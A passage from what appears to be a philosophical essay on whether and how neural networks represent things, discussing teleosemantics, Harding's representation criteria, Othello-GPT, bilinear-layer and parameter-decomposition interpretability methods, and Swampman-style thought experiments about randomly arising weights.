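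We could say that the unit represents whatever activates it in normal conditions, and that poor light isn't normal. This requires a reason to treat good light as normal that doesn't already assume the unit is for detecting dogs. Poor light is normal for a camera that photographs animals at night.

Fodor's solution was that mistakes depend on correct responses, but not the reverse. Further training might stop the unit from responding to horses without affecting its response to dogs, but removing its response to dogs would probably also remove its response to horses. This works if the network mistakes horses for dogs because they look alike. It doesn't help with the unit Olah and colleagues found that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, if the network detects cats and cars separately and neither response depends on the other.

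### Fixing content by function

*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that derive content from function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. A stopped heart still has this function but fails to perform it. If states inside a network have functions in the same sense, they can fail too.

Versions of the theory differ on how to identify a state's function. Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of the system that use the state. In her view, the state represents whatever had to be true for those parts to do their job on the past occasions that explain why the arrangement lasted. Dretske, in his later work, asks why the state came to control behaviour. If a system learned to act on the state because it indicated dogs, indicating dogs became the state's function.

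For the classifier, the relevant history is its training by gradient descent. The unit's activity on photographs of dogs reduced the training error, so training preserved or strengthened that response. Its activity on horses in poor light did not reduce the error and may have increased it. The unit therefore represents dogs, and it misrepresents the horses as dogs.

This answer depends on the training set. If every dog in it stood on grass, the history fits "dog on grass" as well as "dog". If the labellers also mistook horses in dim light for dogs, the history fits "dog or horse in dim light" better than "dog".

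Probes have the same problem. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of a LLaMA model. The probes were 72.2 to 97.3 per cent accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, sometimes to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training data.

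A theory of function also does not determine which states are representations, since a heart has a function but represents nothing. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* argues that we can use teleosemantics to determine when a representation is wrong only after we have some other reason to call the state a representation.

Nicholas Shea's *varitel semantics* (2018) combines function with information. As Harding (2023) summarises it in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a state represents a property if it carries correlational information about the property and this information helps explain how the system performs a *task function*. A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. Shea also accepts structural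 correspondences, such as the match between a map and a city, in place of correlations.

The information must play an *unmediated* role in the explanation. The classifier's unit may also carry information about leads, since many dogs in photographs are on them. But this information helps the classifier label dogs only because leads tend to appear with dogs, so the unit represents dogs and not leads.

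### Where a network's functions could come from

Unlike the classifier, a language model usually has more than one training objective. Harding points out that pre-training and fine-tuning have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt stabilises any behaviour in Shea's sense. Developers and users also select among whole models, because they soon stop using less successful ones.

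The choice can affect what counts as an error. In pre-training, the language model BERT learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. A state that tracks how people usually write could help with these tasks, even when that is ungrammatical. If developers then fine-tune BERT to judge grammar, the same state may lead to wrong answers.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that models fine-tuned on human feedback have the causal and historical relations to the world that content requires, and that a model can have these relations without a body or images. This is plausible where the people giving feedback knew the facts and rewarded accurate answers. If they rewarded answers that merely sounded right, the training history would give the model's states a different function.

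Functions could also come from a designer's purpose, which is what makes a column of mercury a thermometer. Developers decide what a model's outputs are for, but they usually don't assign functions to its hidden units, so those functions would still have to come from how the units contribute to the outputs. If functions depend on training history, it is also unclear whether a network with the same weights that was never trained would have them.

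### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns the main ideas behind these theories into tests that researchers can run. A pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

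Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and leaves fuller theories to determine exactly what the content is. In one imagined case, a version of BERT fine-tuned on grammar wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a noun as a verb.

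Let $h(x)$ be the activation on input $x$, and let $g$ be a probe that assigns a probability to each possible label, such as "noun" or "verb". The activations meet the Information criterion if some probe's average error on new inputs is below a chosen threshold.

The other criteria depend on how later layers read the activation, which is usually unknown. Harding's solution is to consider every accurate probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. An *ablate* intervention $a$ changes the activation so that all of these probes become less certain about the property:

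$$H\big(g(a(h(x)))\big) > H\big(g(h(x))\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The intervention must also satisfy a *control condition*. For every other property $Y$, the corresponding probes $g_Y$ must give nearly the same predictions as before:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h(x))\,\|\,g_Y(a(h(x)))\big) \approx 0.$$

The system uses the information on input $x$ if an ablate intervention makes its output worse.

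A *correct* intervention must satisfy the same control condition, but it moves the probes towards the true label. If $p(x)$ gives the true label a probability of 1, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,g(a(h(x)))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,g(h(x))\big).$$

The activation misrepresents the property on that input if this makes the output better.

Suppose the probes give "waltzes" a 90 per cent probability of being a verb and 10 per cent of being a noun. An intervention that ablates this information might change the probabilities to 50 per cent each, which raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1. An intervention that corrects it might raise the probability of "noun" to 90 per cent, which reduces the divergence from the truth from 3.3 bits to 0.15. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the researcher's explanation passes the test. If that probability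 stays the same, the explanation fails for that part of the network.

When the information leads BERT to a wrong answer on a sentence, an ablation that makes the probes uncertain also brings them closer to the truth, so it might improve BERT's answer. The definition of use would then imply that BERT is not using the information on that sentence, even though the information caused the error. The sensible remedy is to test for use on sentences that BERT gets right.

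No experiment can try every plausible probe or control for every other property, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree. Existing methods approximate the ideal interventions with varying success:

- Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe, removes the directions it reads, and repeats until linear probes fail. This approximates an ablate intervention, but nonlinear probes may still succeed, and removing the part of speech of "waltzes" may disturb that of another word.
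- Gradient-based editing changes an activation step by step to reduce a probe's error, which approximates a correct intervention. Harding cites work of this kind by Giulianelli and colleagues from 2018 on how language models track grammatical agreement. Harding also suggests adding a penalty for changes in the predictions of other probes.
- Interchange interventions copy a value from another input. They correct an error only if the network represents the property correctly on that other input, which researchers can't take for granted.

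### How close Othello-GPT comes

Othello-GPT, the small network trained on lists of moves, comes close to meeting all three criteria. Yetman reports that, at its best, it predicted legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When its creators retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree and tested it on ordinary games, the figure was 99.98 per cent. Memorising move sequences would not explain this success.

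Linear probes can recover the board state from the network's activations, which shows that the network meets the Information criterion. Editing the activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine" made the network predict moves that fit the altered board, which is evidence that it uses this information.

After such an edit, the activation no longer matches the real game, and the predicted moves are wrong in a way that reflects the mismatch. So misrepresentation is possible in principle, which is all that Harding's informal criterion requires. But Harding's formal test requires an intervention that removes errors, and these edits introduce them. To run the test, a researcher would need positions in which the unedited network predicts an illegal move and the probes misread a relevant square. Correcting that square should then make the illegal move less likely. Only one or two in every 10,000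 moves are illegal, so there would be few positions to test.

The network's use of its board representation also varies over the course of a game. Yetman reports that Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it computes the board. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the network can usually output a legal move without computing who owns each disc.

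### Whether there is an error to represent

The formal test works only if someone has already decided what the right answer is. Geiger and colleagues describe a problem with instead deriving content from a state's causal role in an algorithm. Suppose a network almost implements the algorithm that compares two pairs, but treats one unequal pair as equal. The network seems to misrepresent that pair. But a second algorithm that differs only in treating that pair as equal describes the network perfectly, and relative to this algorithm the network makes no error.

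For example, their hand-built network wrongly answers "different" on the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0). Unit H, which responds to a gap in the second pair, has an activation of only 0.001. If we raise it to 1, its value for an ordinary unequal pair, the network answers "same". By Harding's test, H misrepresented the second pair as equal. But we can also describe the network as checking whether the smaller gap is less than 1/199 of the larger, in which case its original answer was right.

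We can speak of misrepresentation only if we prefer the less accurate description, the simpler algorithm. Geiger and colleagues consider two possible reasons for preferring it. It may be a better guide to what the network will do in other cases, or the larger system may tend to correct the unusual answer as an error, so that the simpler algorithm serves as an ideal the system moves towards.

Function-based theories offer another reason, since the training objective can determine what counts as an error without referring to an algorithm. This doesn't apply to the hand-built network, which was never trained. Its designers built it for zeros and ones, so their purpose doesn't clearly determine the right answer for 0.001 either.

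A simple description of a model doesn't always justify calling the answers that don't fit it errors. The description also has to be right often enough to be useful. GPT-2 did about as well as chance on the weekday problems. We could describe it as adding days and making many mistakes, but this would predict almost nothing about its answers.

The disagreement is harder to resolve when a network relies on a shortcut. Yetman discusses a study by McCoy and colleagues in which BERT had to judge whether one sentence entails another. It tended to predict entailment when the second sentence used only words from the first, as in "The judge saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the judge". If causal role determines content, the relevant state correctly represents that the sentences share words. But the training labels recorded entailment, and shared words helped only because they were a sign of it. On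 a theory like Shea's, the state therefore arguably represents entailment and is wrong in this example.

Yetman thinks that a definition of representation needs no criterion for misrepresentation, because a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain whether its user succeeds or fails. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways can do well with a map that is wrong about all the other roads.

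These examples count against any simple link between accuracy and success. They don't show that representations lack content that can be wrong, because we can call the second map inaccurate only if it represents the other roads. Yetman's argument seems to justify leaving misrepresentation out of the experimental tests, but not out of the concept. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also calls Harding's criterion redundant for its purposes, but the paper's criteria for belief include accuracy, and a state that we can score for accuracy can presumably be inaccurate.

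### Genuine representations, idealised models or a gloss

Yetman defends the realist view that some behaviour of language models depends on representations of the kind cognitive scientists use to explain animal and human behaviour. On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman considers these conditions jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are all necessary.

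Yetman's evidence against the main rival explanation, that a model looks up memorised answers, includes Othello-GPT and an experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a GPT model 60 examples pairing colours' numerical codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time. The figure was 36 per cent when they systematically shifted all the pairings but kept the relations between colours the same, and 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairings randomly. The model was unlikely to have seen the shifted pairings before, so it evidently used the structure of the colour space.

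Yetman doesn't treat such behaviour as proof, because a driver might reach an unfamiliar school by using a map, trying every road or always turning right. The realist case therefore also needs probes and interventions. It leaves open whether the model represents colours themselves or only facts about how people write about them.

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) asks whether a whole network represents its subject in the way a scientific model does. In a simple regression that predicts weight from height, each variable corresponds to something measurable. Physicists have also modelled fluids as points that move around a grid in discrete steps. This model reproduces large-scale flows, even though its parts don't correspond to the parts of a real fluid. Duede thinks trained networks are like the fluid model. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the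 world, but we have no good reason to believe that their hidden units and weights generally do.

This conflicts with Yetman's position less than it seems, because Yetman is concerned with states that have a function inside a system, and Duede regards it as trivial that networks have representations in that sense. Harding's criteria suggest it isn't trivial, since a probe may decode a property the network never uses. Duede's claim is also about the evidence available in general. The edits to single squares in Othello-GPT provide detailed evidence of the kind Duede found lacking, but only for one small network and one board game.

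On the philosopher Frances Egan's deflationary account, the core of a computational theory is the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Statements about what the mechanism's states represent in the world are a *gloss*, which researchers add to show how the calculation helps the system deal with its surroundings. For example, an image filter that finds sharp changes in brightness performs the same calculation everywhere. We may label its output "edges of objects" in a furnished room and "cracks" in a tunnel, but these labels are not part of the calculation.

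This view makes sense of the disjunction problem, because it holds that there is no hidden fact about whether the unit means "dog". Other philosophers question whether anyone has explained how physical states get their content. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* describes a common complaint that existing theories presuppose the relation between a state and its object that they are meant to explain.

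The main argument against treating content as optional is that explanations need it. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* quotes the claim that even when we can identify the neural causes of behaviour, we understand why they produce it only by relating them to things in the environment. The weights explain why a certain photograph activates the classifier's unit, but to explain why activating it usually leads to the right label, we have to mention dogs. Egan can accept this, since an explanation may need a gloss. But the choice between "dog" and "dog or horse in poor light" would then depend partly on what the researcher wanted to explain.

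## Whether representations follow from a network's structural description

If a network's representations depended only on the network, a researcher could in principle work them out from its weights without any data. Several methods attempt part of this, and they differ in how much information they need beyond the weights.

### Reading weights directly

The weights in the first layer of an image classifier are the easiest to read. Each weight connects a unit to a single pixel and colour, so a researcher can display a unit's weights as a small picture. If the weights are positive on the left and negative on the right, the unit responds most to an edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right.

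In deeper layers, a weight connects two hidden units, so a weight of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what each unit responds to. *Visualizing Weights* labels each unit with a generated picture that strongly activates it. These labels show that the incoming weights of InceptionV1's car detector favour windows positioned above wheels. Generating the pictures requires only the weights, but a person still has to recognise what they show.

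Units also affect one another through the layers between them. Researchers can study this by multiplying the weight matrices of neighbouring layers and ignoring the activation functions. *Visualizing Weights* calls the result *expanded weights*. In one case, researchers used them to find that a unit detects the absence of colour at the centre of its patch.

Expanded weights can also mislead. In the hand-built same-or-different network, unit G computes

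$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = |x_1 - x_2| .$$

Without the ReLUs, the two terms cancel, so G's expanded weights are all zero and G appears to ignore its inputs. *Visualizing Weights* reports the same failure in InceptionV1, for units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture whichever side the fine texture is on. Networks also have far too many weights to examine them all, so researchers usually look at the largest and don't know how much the many small ones matter.

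An independent researcher has proposed on a forum that we could deduce a unit's general role from its place in the network. Early units would mostly represent elements of the input, late units would represent elements of the output, and middle units would link the two. The proposal also classifies units by whether their inputs tend to be active together and by whether the unit is active more or less often than those inputs. The researcher hasn't tested these predictions and says the software needed to do so doesn't exist yet. The predictions also depend on how often units are active, which varies with the data. If they are correct, we could infer from them that a unit detects something in the input, but not what it detects.

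### Bilinear layers

Activation functions are what make expanded weights unreliable, so some researchers use layers that don't have them. In a *bilinear* layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input:

$$h_a = (w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x).$$

The weights of a bilinear layer define a *third-order tensor*, a table with three indices that records how strongly each pair of inputs affects each unit. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that these layers perform only slightly worse than the kind most current language models use.

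To find out what drives one output, a researcher adds up the unit-level tables according to each unit's weight in that output. The result is a symmetric matrix $Q$, and the output is

$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2 ,$$

where the $e_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$ and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern over the inputs. The output depends on how closely the input matches each pattern, squared and multiplied by the eigenvalue. This is an exact rewriting of the layer's calculation.

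For example, the colour of a disc in Othello is the product of $m$, which records whose disc it is, and $t$, which records whose turn it is. A bilinear unit can compute this in one step, and the decomposition gives

$$m\,t = \tfrac14 (m+t)^2 - \tfrac14 (m-t)^2 .$$

The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½. Anyone could compute these from the weights without seeing a game, but the weights alone don't establish that $m$ stands for ownership and $t$ for the turn.

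Pearce and colleagues applied the method to networks with one bilinear layer, trained on handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the two strongest patterns with positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Networks trained from different random starts had similar leading patterns, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a few patterns barely affected accuracy. Pearce and colleagues also used the patterns to construct masks, without running the network on any images, and these masks made it misread digits.

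Pearce and colleagues' most impressive result is on a puzzle where solvers had to work out how someone had labelled a set of digit images. An image was labelled "true" if it resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint to find this rule. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector was the picture of the 1. The formula squares the match between an image and the eigenvector, so the same eigenvector also accounts for the negative.

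This analysis used no images, but it did require knowing the input format. The weights into a fully connected layer form a plain list, and to display that list as a picture, someone has to know that it describes a 28 by 28 grid. If we shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way before training, the network could learn the task equally well, but the eigenvector would look like noise until someone undid the shuffle.

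The method requires more information from outside the weights when it is applied to deeper networks. It starts from an output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, and nobody knows in advance which directions matter in the middle of a language model. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, which they had trained on activations and therefore on data. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a calculation that combines "not" with a negative word to favour a positive word next. Its two main eigenvectors predicted the activation of the corresponding autoencoder latent with a correlation of 0.66. They chose this example because it was clear, and warn that an eigenvector need not have a single meaning.

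Tracing the calculation back through several layers without autoencoders would quickly become unmanageable. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows as the network's width raised to the power of its depth. A three-layer network with a width of 512 would have about 134 million.

### Splitting the weights into parts

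Parameter decomposition looks for the mechanisms of ordinary networks in their weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reasons that researchers should look there because gradient descent encodes the mechanisms in the weights. The simplest approach applies singular value decomposition to each weight matrix. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains that this can't separate mechanisms in superposition and that it handles only one layer at a time, although a mechanism may span several.

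That paper introduced a method that splits all the weights at once into components that add up to the original network, with as few as possible in use on any one input. Apollo Research reports that it mostly recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, but that it needed a lot of tuning and left some mechanisms mixed together. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made the approach cheaper by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

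$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top .$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, from the incoming activations and writes along another, $u_c$. The matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns.

The same matrix can be split in many ways, and the method uses data to choose between them. Suppose a network copies two numbers from its input to its output. Its weight matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

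If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one part per input and the second needs both. The reverse is true if the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1). A method that minimises the number of parts in use will therefore find different mechanisms in the same weights, depending on which inputs it is given.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. A second network takes the model's activations on a text and predicts how important each part is at each token. Training then involves removing the parts predicted to be unimportant, in various combinations, including ones chosen to do the most damage, to check that the model's output stays roughly the same.

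The test is strict so that it rules out lookup tables. Someone could invent one component for every training text, design it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and call it unimportant everywhere else. These components would fit the training data perfectly but have no connection to the model's mechanisms. They would fail the test because adding back the components for other texts would disturb the output.

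The method found about 10,000 parts in active use, with an average of 205 used at each token. Many had a recognisable role. For example, two parts in an attention layer worked together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". These roles often spanned several attention heads, so examining one head at a time would have missed them. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model completes emoticons by editing a single part, though they chose that example because it looked easy.

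The decomposition is far from complete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with nonzero importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. In the strict test, the divergence between the outputs rose from 0.83 when the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps to 40.2 when it ran for 320. They argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, because an extreme search can exploit random interference between parts that do almost nothing, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

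They also acknowledge that their diagrams of how the parts influence one another are not full explanations, since nobody could compute the model's output from a diagram alone. To interpret a part, they still look at the texts on which it matters.

### The argument from structure to representation

Even if these methods improve a great deal, it is a separate question whether the structural description settles what a network represents. A short argument says that it does, once we also have the input:

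1. The architecture, weights and input fix every activation.
2. A representation is nothing beyond those activations.
3. So a network's representations follow from its structure and its input.

The first premise is true, apart from rounding on real hardware, and the conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement must be about the second premise.

The argument works for vehicles because we can calculate them from the activations, whether a vehicle is the activation of one unit, a component along some direction or a point on a curve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest that a network's properties *supervene* on low-level mathematical facts about it, which means that two networks can't differ in those properties without differing in the low-level facts.

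Researchers can't tell from a network's structural description which of the countless directions in a layer are representational vehicles. Geiger and colleagues imagine neuroscientists who can record and alter any neuron in a living brain as precisely as they like. Many philosophers and scientists have argued that these neuroscientists would still be a long way from explaining thought. Interpretability researchers already have this kind of access to artificial networks and are in much the same position.

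The second premise is much more doubtful when applied to content. It is true by definition in the engineering sense of "representation", but in the explanatory sense it implies that the same activations in the same network must always be about the same thing.

The word "input" can hide the problem because it can be read in two ways. In the first premise, an input is a list of numbers. If "input" also includes what the numbers measure, the conclusion becomes more plausible, but content no longer follows from the structure and the numbers alone.

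### Temperatures and prices

Suppose a weather station and a trading firm each use a copy of the same-or-different network. The weather station gives its copy the morning and evening temperatures at two places, with 1 for warm and 0 for cold. The trading firm gives its copy the opening and closing prices of two shares, with 1 for high and 0 for low. On the input (1,0,1,1), both copies have the same activations. Unit A, which is active when the first number is larger than the second, has an activation of 1. At the weather station this means the first place got colder, and at the trading firm it means the first share fell.

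If A represents cooling in one copy and a falling price in the other, the second premise is false. Whether we accept that it does depends on what we think determines what A represents.

According to the internal-role answer, A's content comes from its role inside the network. Both copies of A then represent the first number as larger than the second, and the numbers stand for temperatures or prices only because of how people use the networks. The second premise then needs only a small correction, because a unit's role depends on the weights as well as the activations.

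Geiger and colleagues use a more modest version. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, then derive the content of the states in between. For example, if the last two inputs represent facial expressions, a variable that records whether they are equal represents the two faces as having the same expression. Geiger and colleagues don't commit to the stronger view, *conceptual role semantics*, which holds that a state's content is nothing more than its role.

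On the modest version, the structural description helps determine what a network represents. Once we know that the first two inputs are a morning and an evening temperature, the weights are enough to show that A detects cooling. But this version doesn't explain what gives the inputs their content.

The stronger view avoids that gap, but it prevents us from using A's content to explain some errors. Suppose a broken thermometer reports a warm morning as cold, and A stays inactive even though the place got colder. If A's content concerns only the two numbers, A is not in error, so its content can't explain why the forecast was wrong.

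Roles are also hard to separate. A small change to one weight alters the role of every unit whose effects pass through it, so if roles determine content, each training step would change the content of much of the network. A defender of this view can say that only some connections count, but then has to say which ones and why. A state's role in an algorithm also depends on which re-descriptions of the activations we allow, because almost any algorithm fits the network if we allow all of them.

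On the externalist view, content depends on what the network's states are connected to, so A represents cooling at the weather station and a fall in price at the trading firm. Most people would describe the two copies this way.

But each state is connected to many things. Landau and Keren point out that the path from a dog to a brain state includes a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina, and that we can't tell from a causal connection which of these the state represents. At the weather station, A's activation depends on the air temperature, the voltage in a sensor and a number in a file.

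Another objection is that an engineer could switch one network between the two data sources every second, and its content would keep changing even though nothing inside it changed. An externalist can accept this. A thermometer carried from the kitchen to the garden also starts to measure a different temperature without any change in how it works.

A more serious worry is that external content seems to have no effect on the network. Given the same numbers, both copies perform the same calculation, whatever the numbers measure. We don't need external content to explain that calculation. But if we also want to explain why the weather station's forecasts are usually correct, we have to mention that A's activity correlates with cooling.

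According to the **historical answer**, what a state represents depends on how it came to be there. Suppose one of the networks got its weights from training on temperatures. A then represents cooling even if someone later feeds the network prices, and its response to a falling price is a kind of error. That seems reasonable on the first day the network receives prices, but much less so if the trading firm has used it successfully for ten years.

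The question has a practical form in language models. A model receives each token as a number, and the list matching numbers to pieces of text is usually in a separate file. Someone with the weights but not that file could compute every activation and still not know which token was "dog". Matching the tokens to those of another model by their similarities might help, but only if that model's tokens were already known.

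### A network whose weights arose by chance

The historical answer faces a well-known objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson, which Landau and Keren apply to AI. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a human being. This *Swampman* has the same brain organisation as the original but no evolutionary history or past experience. If content comes from history, none of Swampman's brain states are about anything.

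The equivalent for a network is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of a trained one. For the small digit network, with its 13,002 weights and biases stored in 16 bits each, the odds of a match are about one in $10^{62{,}600}$, but the argument only requires that a match be possible. The two networks give the same activations on every photograph, so every probe and intervention gives the same result on both.

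On the internal-role answer, the twin networks have the same content. On the externalist answer, they have the same content once someone connects them to the same camera. On the historical answer, only the trained network's states represent digits, and a researcher would have to learn this from the training records because no experiment on the two files could reveal it.

A defender can reply that history explains something the other answers leave out. The trained network has a unit that responds to loops because that response reduced the training error, whereas the chance network has the same unit only by chance. This explains well why the unit exists, but it does less to explain how the unit helps with the next photograph, because it helps in the same way in both networks.

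The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a more flexible reply. As Landau and Keren summarise it, Swampman has no settled content at first but can acquire it by interacting with the world, learning from feedback and developing stable patterns of success and failure. Developers can act on feedback about a network even if its weights are frozen and it can't learn from the feedback itself. If they test the chance network, find that it reads digits well and keep it for that reason, its success now helps to explain why it is still in use. Keeping it for that reason is selection, and picking the best of many random networks is a training method, though a very poor one.

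On this version of the historical view, a chance network lacks content only until someone starts to rely on it, which makes the conclusion easier to accept. But the network then gains content without changing, and it is unclear how much successful use is enough. Copied networks cause less difficulty. A copy has its weights because the original's weights worked, so it can plausibly share the original's history.

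Whether history matters for prediction is a separate issue. Geiger and colleagues argue that to predict how a system will handle new situations or further training, we need to understand both its causal role and how it learns. Their argument concerns future learning, so it does not favour the historical answer. If we train the twins further with the same method on the same data, they will change in exactly the same way, whatever their pasts.

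Knowledge of a network's past can still help a researcher guess how it will behave on untested inputs. The weights also provide evidence about that past, as when Pearce and colleagues recovered the picture behind the labelling puzzle. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because a network that had the same weights by chance would contain the same picture, even though no image of a 1 had played any part in producing it.

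### What each definition adds to the structural description

Each of the main definitions of representation, not only those on which a representation can be wrong, needs additions to the network's structural description. Changing these additions can change what the network counts as representing, even when the network stays the same.

| Definition | What someone must add | How the answer can change for the same network |
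|---|---|---|
| Decodable information | An input distribution, labels and a class of decoders | Linear probes of Othello-GPT can decode "mine" and "yours" but not black and white |
| A direction or shape | An input distribution and a rule for what counts as a feature, plus a metric for claims about angles or distances | Two concept directions can be 45 degrees apart with one inner product and perpendicular with another |
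| A pattern of similarities | A set of inputs and a similarity measure | The agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in a larger collection of images |
| A variable the network computes with | A candidate algorithm, a class of admissible maps and a set of inputs to swap | In the last layer of a small network, an algorithm fitted poorly with linear maps and almost perfectly with nonlinear ones |
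| A state with content that can be wrong | A task that sets the standard for errors and, depending on the theory, the source of the inputs or the network's history | A state in BERT may be right about which words two sentences share or wrong about whether one entails the other |

The most common addition is the input distribution. The weights determine the network's response to every possible input, but not which inputs occur. At the weather station, unit A has no connection to the temperatures at the second place. With the same weights, a probe could still use A to predict cooling at the second place if the two places usually cool down together, but not if their weather is unrelated.

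Methods that start from the weights also depend on more than the weights. Parameter decomposition depends on the input distribution, and the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer depend on which output direction is chosen.

Some additions, such as the restriction to linear decoders, have a basis in the network's structure. The researcher chooses others, but this doesn't make the results arbitrary. Once the dataset, the labels and the class of decoders are specified, whether a property is decodable from a layer is a matter of fact that anyone with the weights can check. The same is true of the next three definitions, once their additions are precise enough.

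The last definition is different because it requires us to decide whether content depends on a network's history, its present connections or its internal roles. Complete records of the network's training and surroundings would not settle this, and neither would any further measurement.

### Whether networks contain their own explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic about what researchers can find inside a network. On their *Explanatory View*, a network that generalises to new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over its learned representations. They call the ideal form of this explanation the *ur-explanation*. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the network's, so predicting the right outputs isn't enough.

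Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this view with the *no-miracles argument* from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific predictions would be a miracle if our best theories weren't at least roughly true. They apply it to both networks and researchers' explanations of them. If a network predicts new data extremely well, its internal structure probably corresponds to structure in the world. If a researcher's explanation predicts the activations in every layer, and the activations also behave like representations when the researcher intervenes on them, the explanation probably matches the ur-explanation.

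The first use makes it reasonable to expect some correspondence between a successful network and the world, but it doesn't determine what the network represents. Success on photographs, like a training history, can fit the content "dog on grass" just as well as "dog".

The second use gives a good reason to trust an explanation that passes demanding tests. It gives much less reason to accept the further claim that the ur-explanation is unique, because two different algorithms matched Méloux and colleagues' exclusive-or network perfectly.

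Faithfulness doesn't single out one explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has a trivial explanation, the full record of its calculations on an input. This record is perfectly faithful because it proves that the input leads to the output and its activations match the network's exactly. They say it isn't a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating.

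Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts its readers already have and on what they want to do with it. Someone who wants a guarantee of safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. Choosing a tool also means making assumptions. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that features are linear and rarely active.

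These concessions are hard to reconcile with the idea that a network has a single explanation for researchers to extract. A weaker claim fits the evidence better. Researchers can discover what a network calculates, but several summaries of those calculations may be accurate, and the choice between them depends partly on what the summary is for.

Even if the weaker claim is true, people might not be able to understand the summaries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, without arguing for it, that people could understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour if they had enough time and good tools. If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are wrong, some networks rely on what they call *alien concepts*, which affect the output but which no person could grasp. Researchers could still calculate every activation and predict the effect of changing it, but they couldn't say what it represented.
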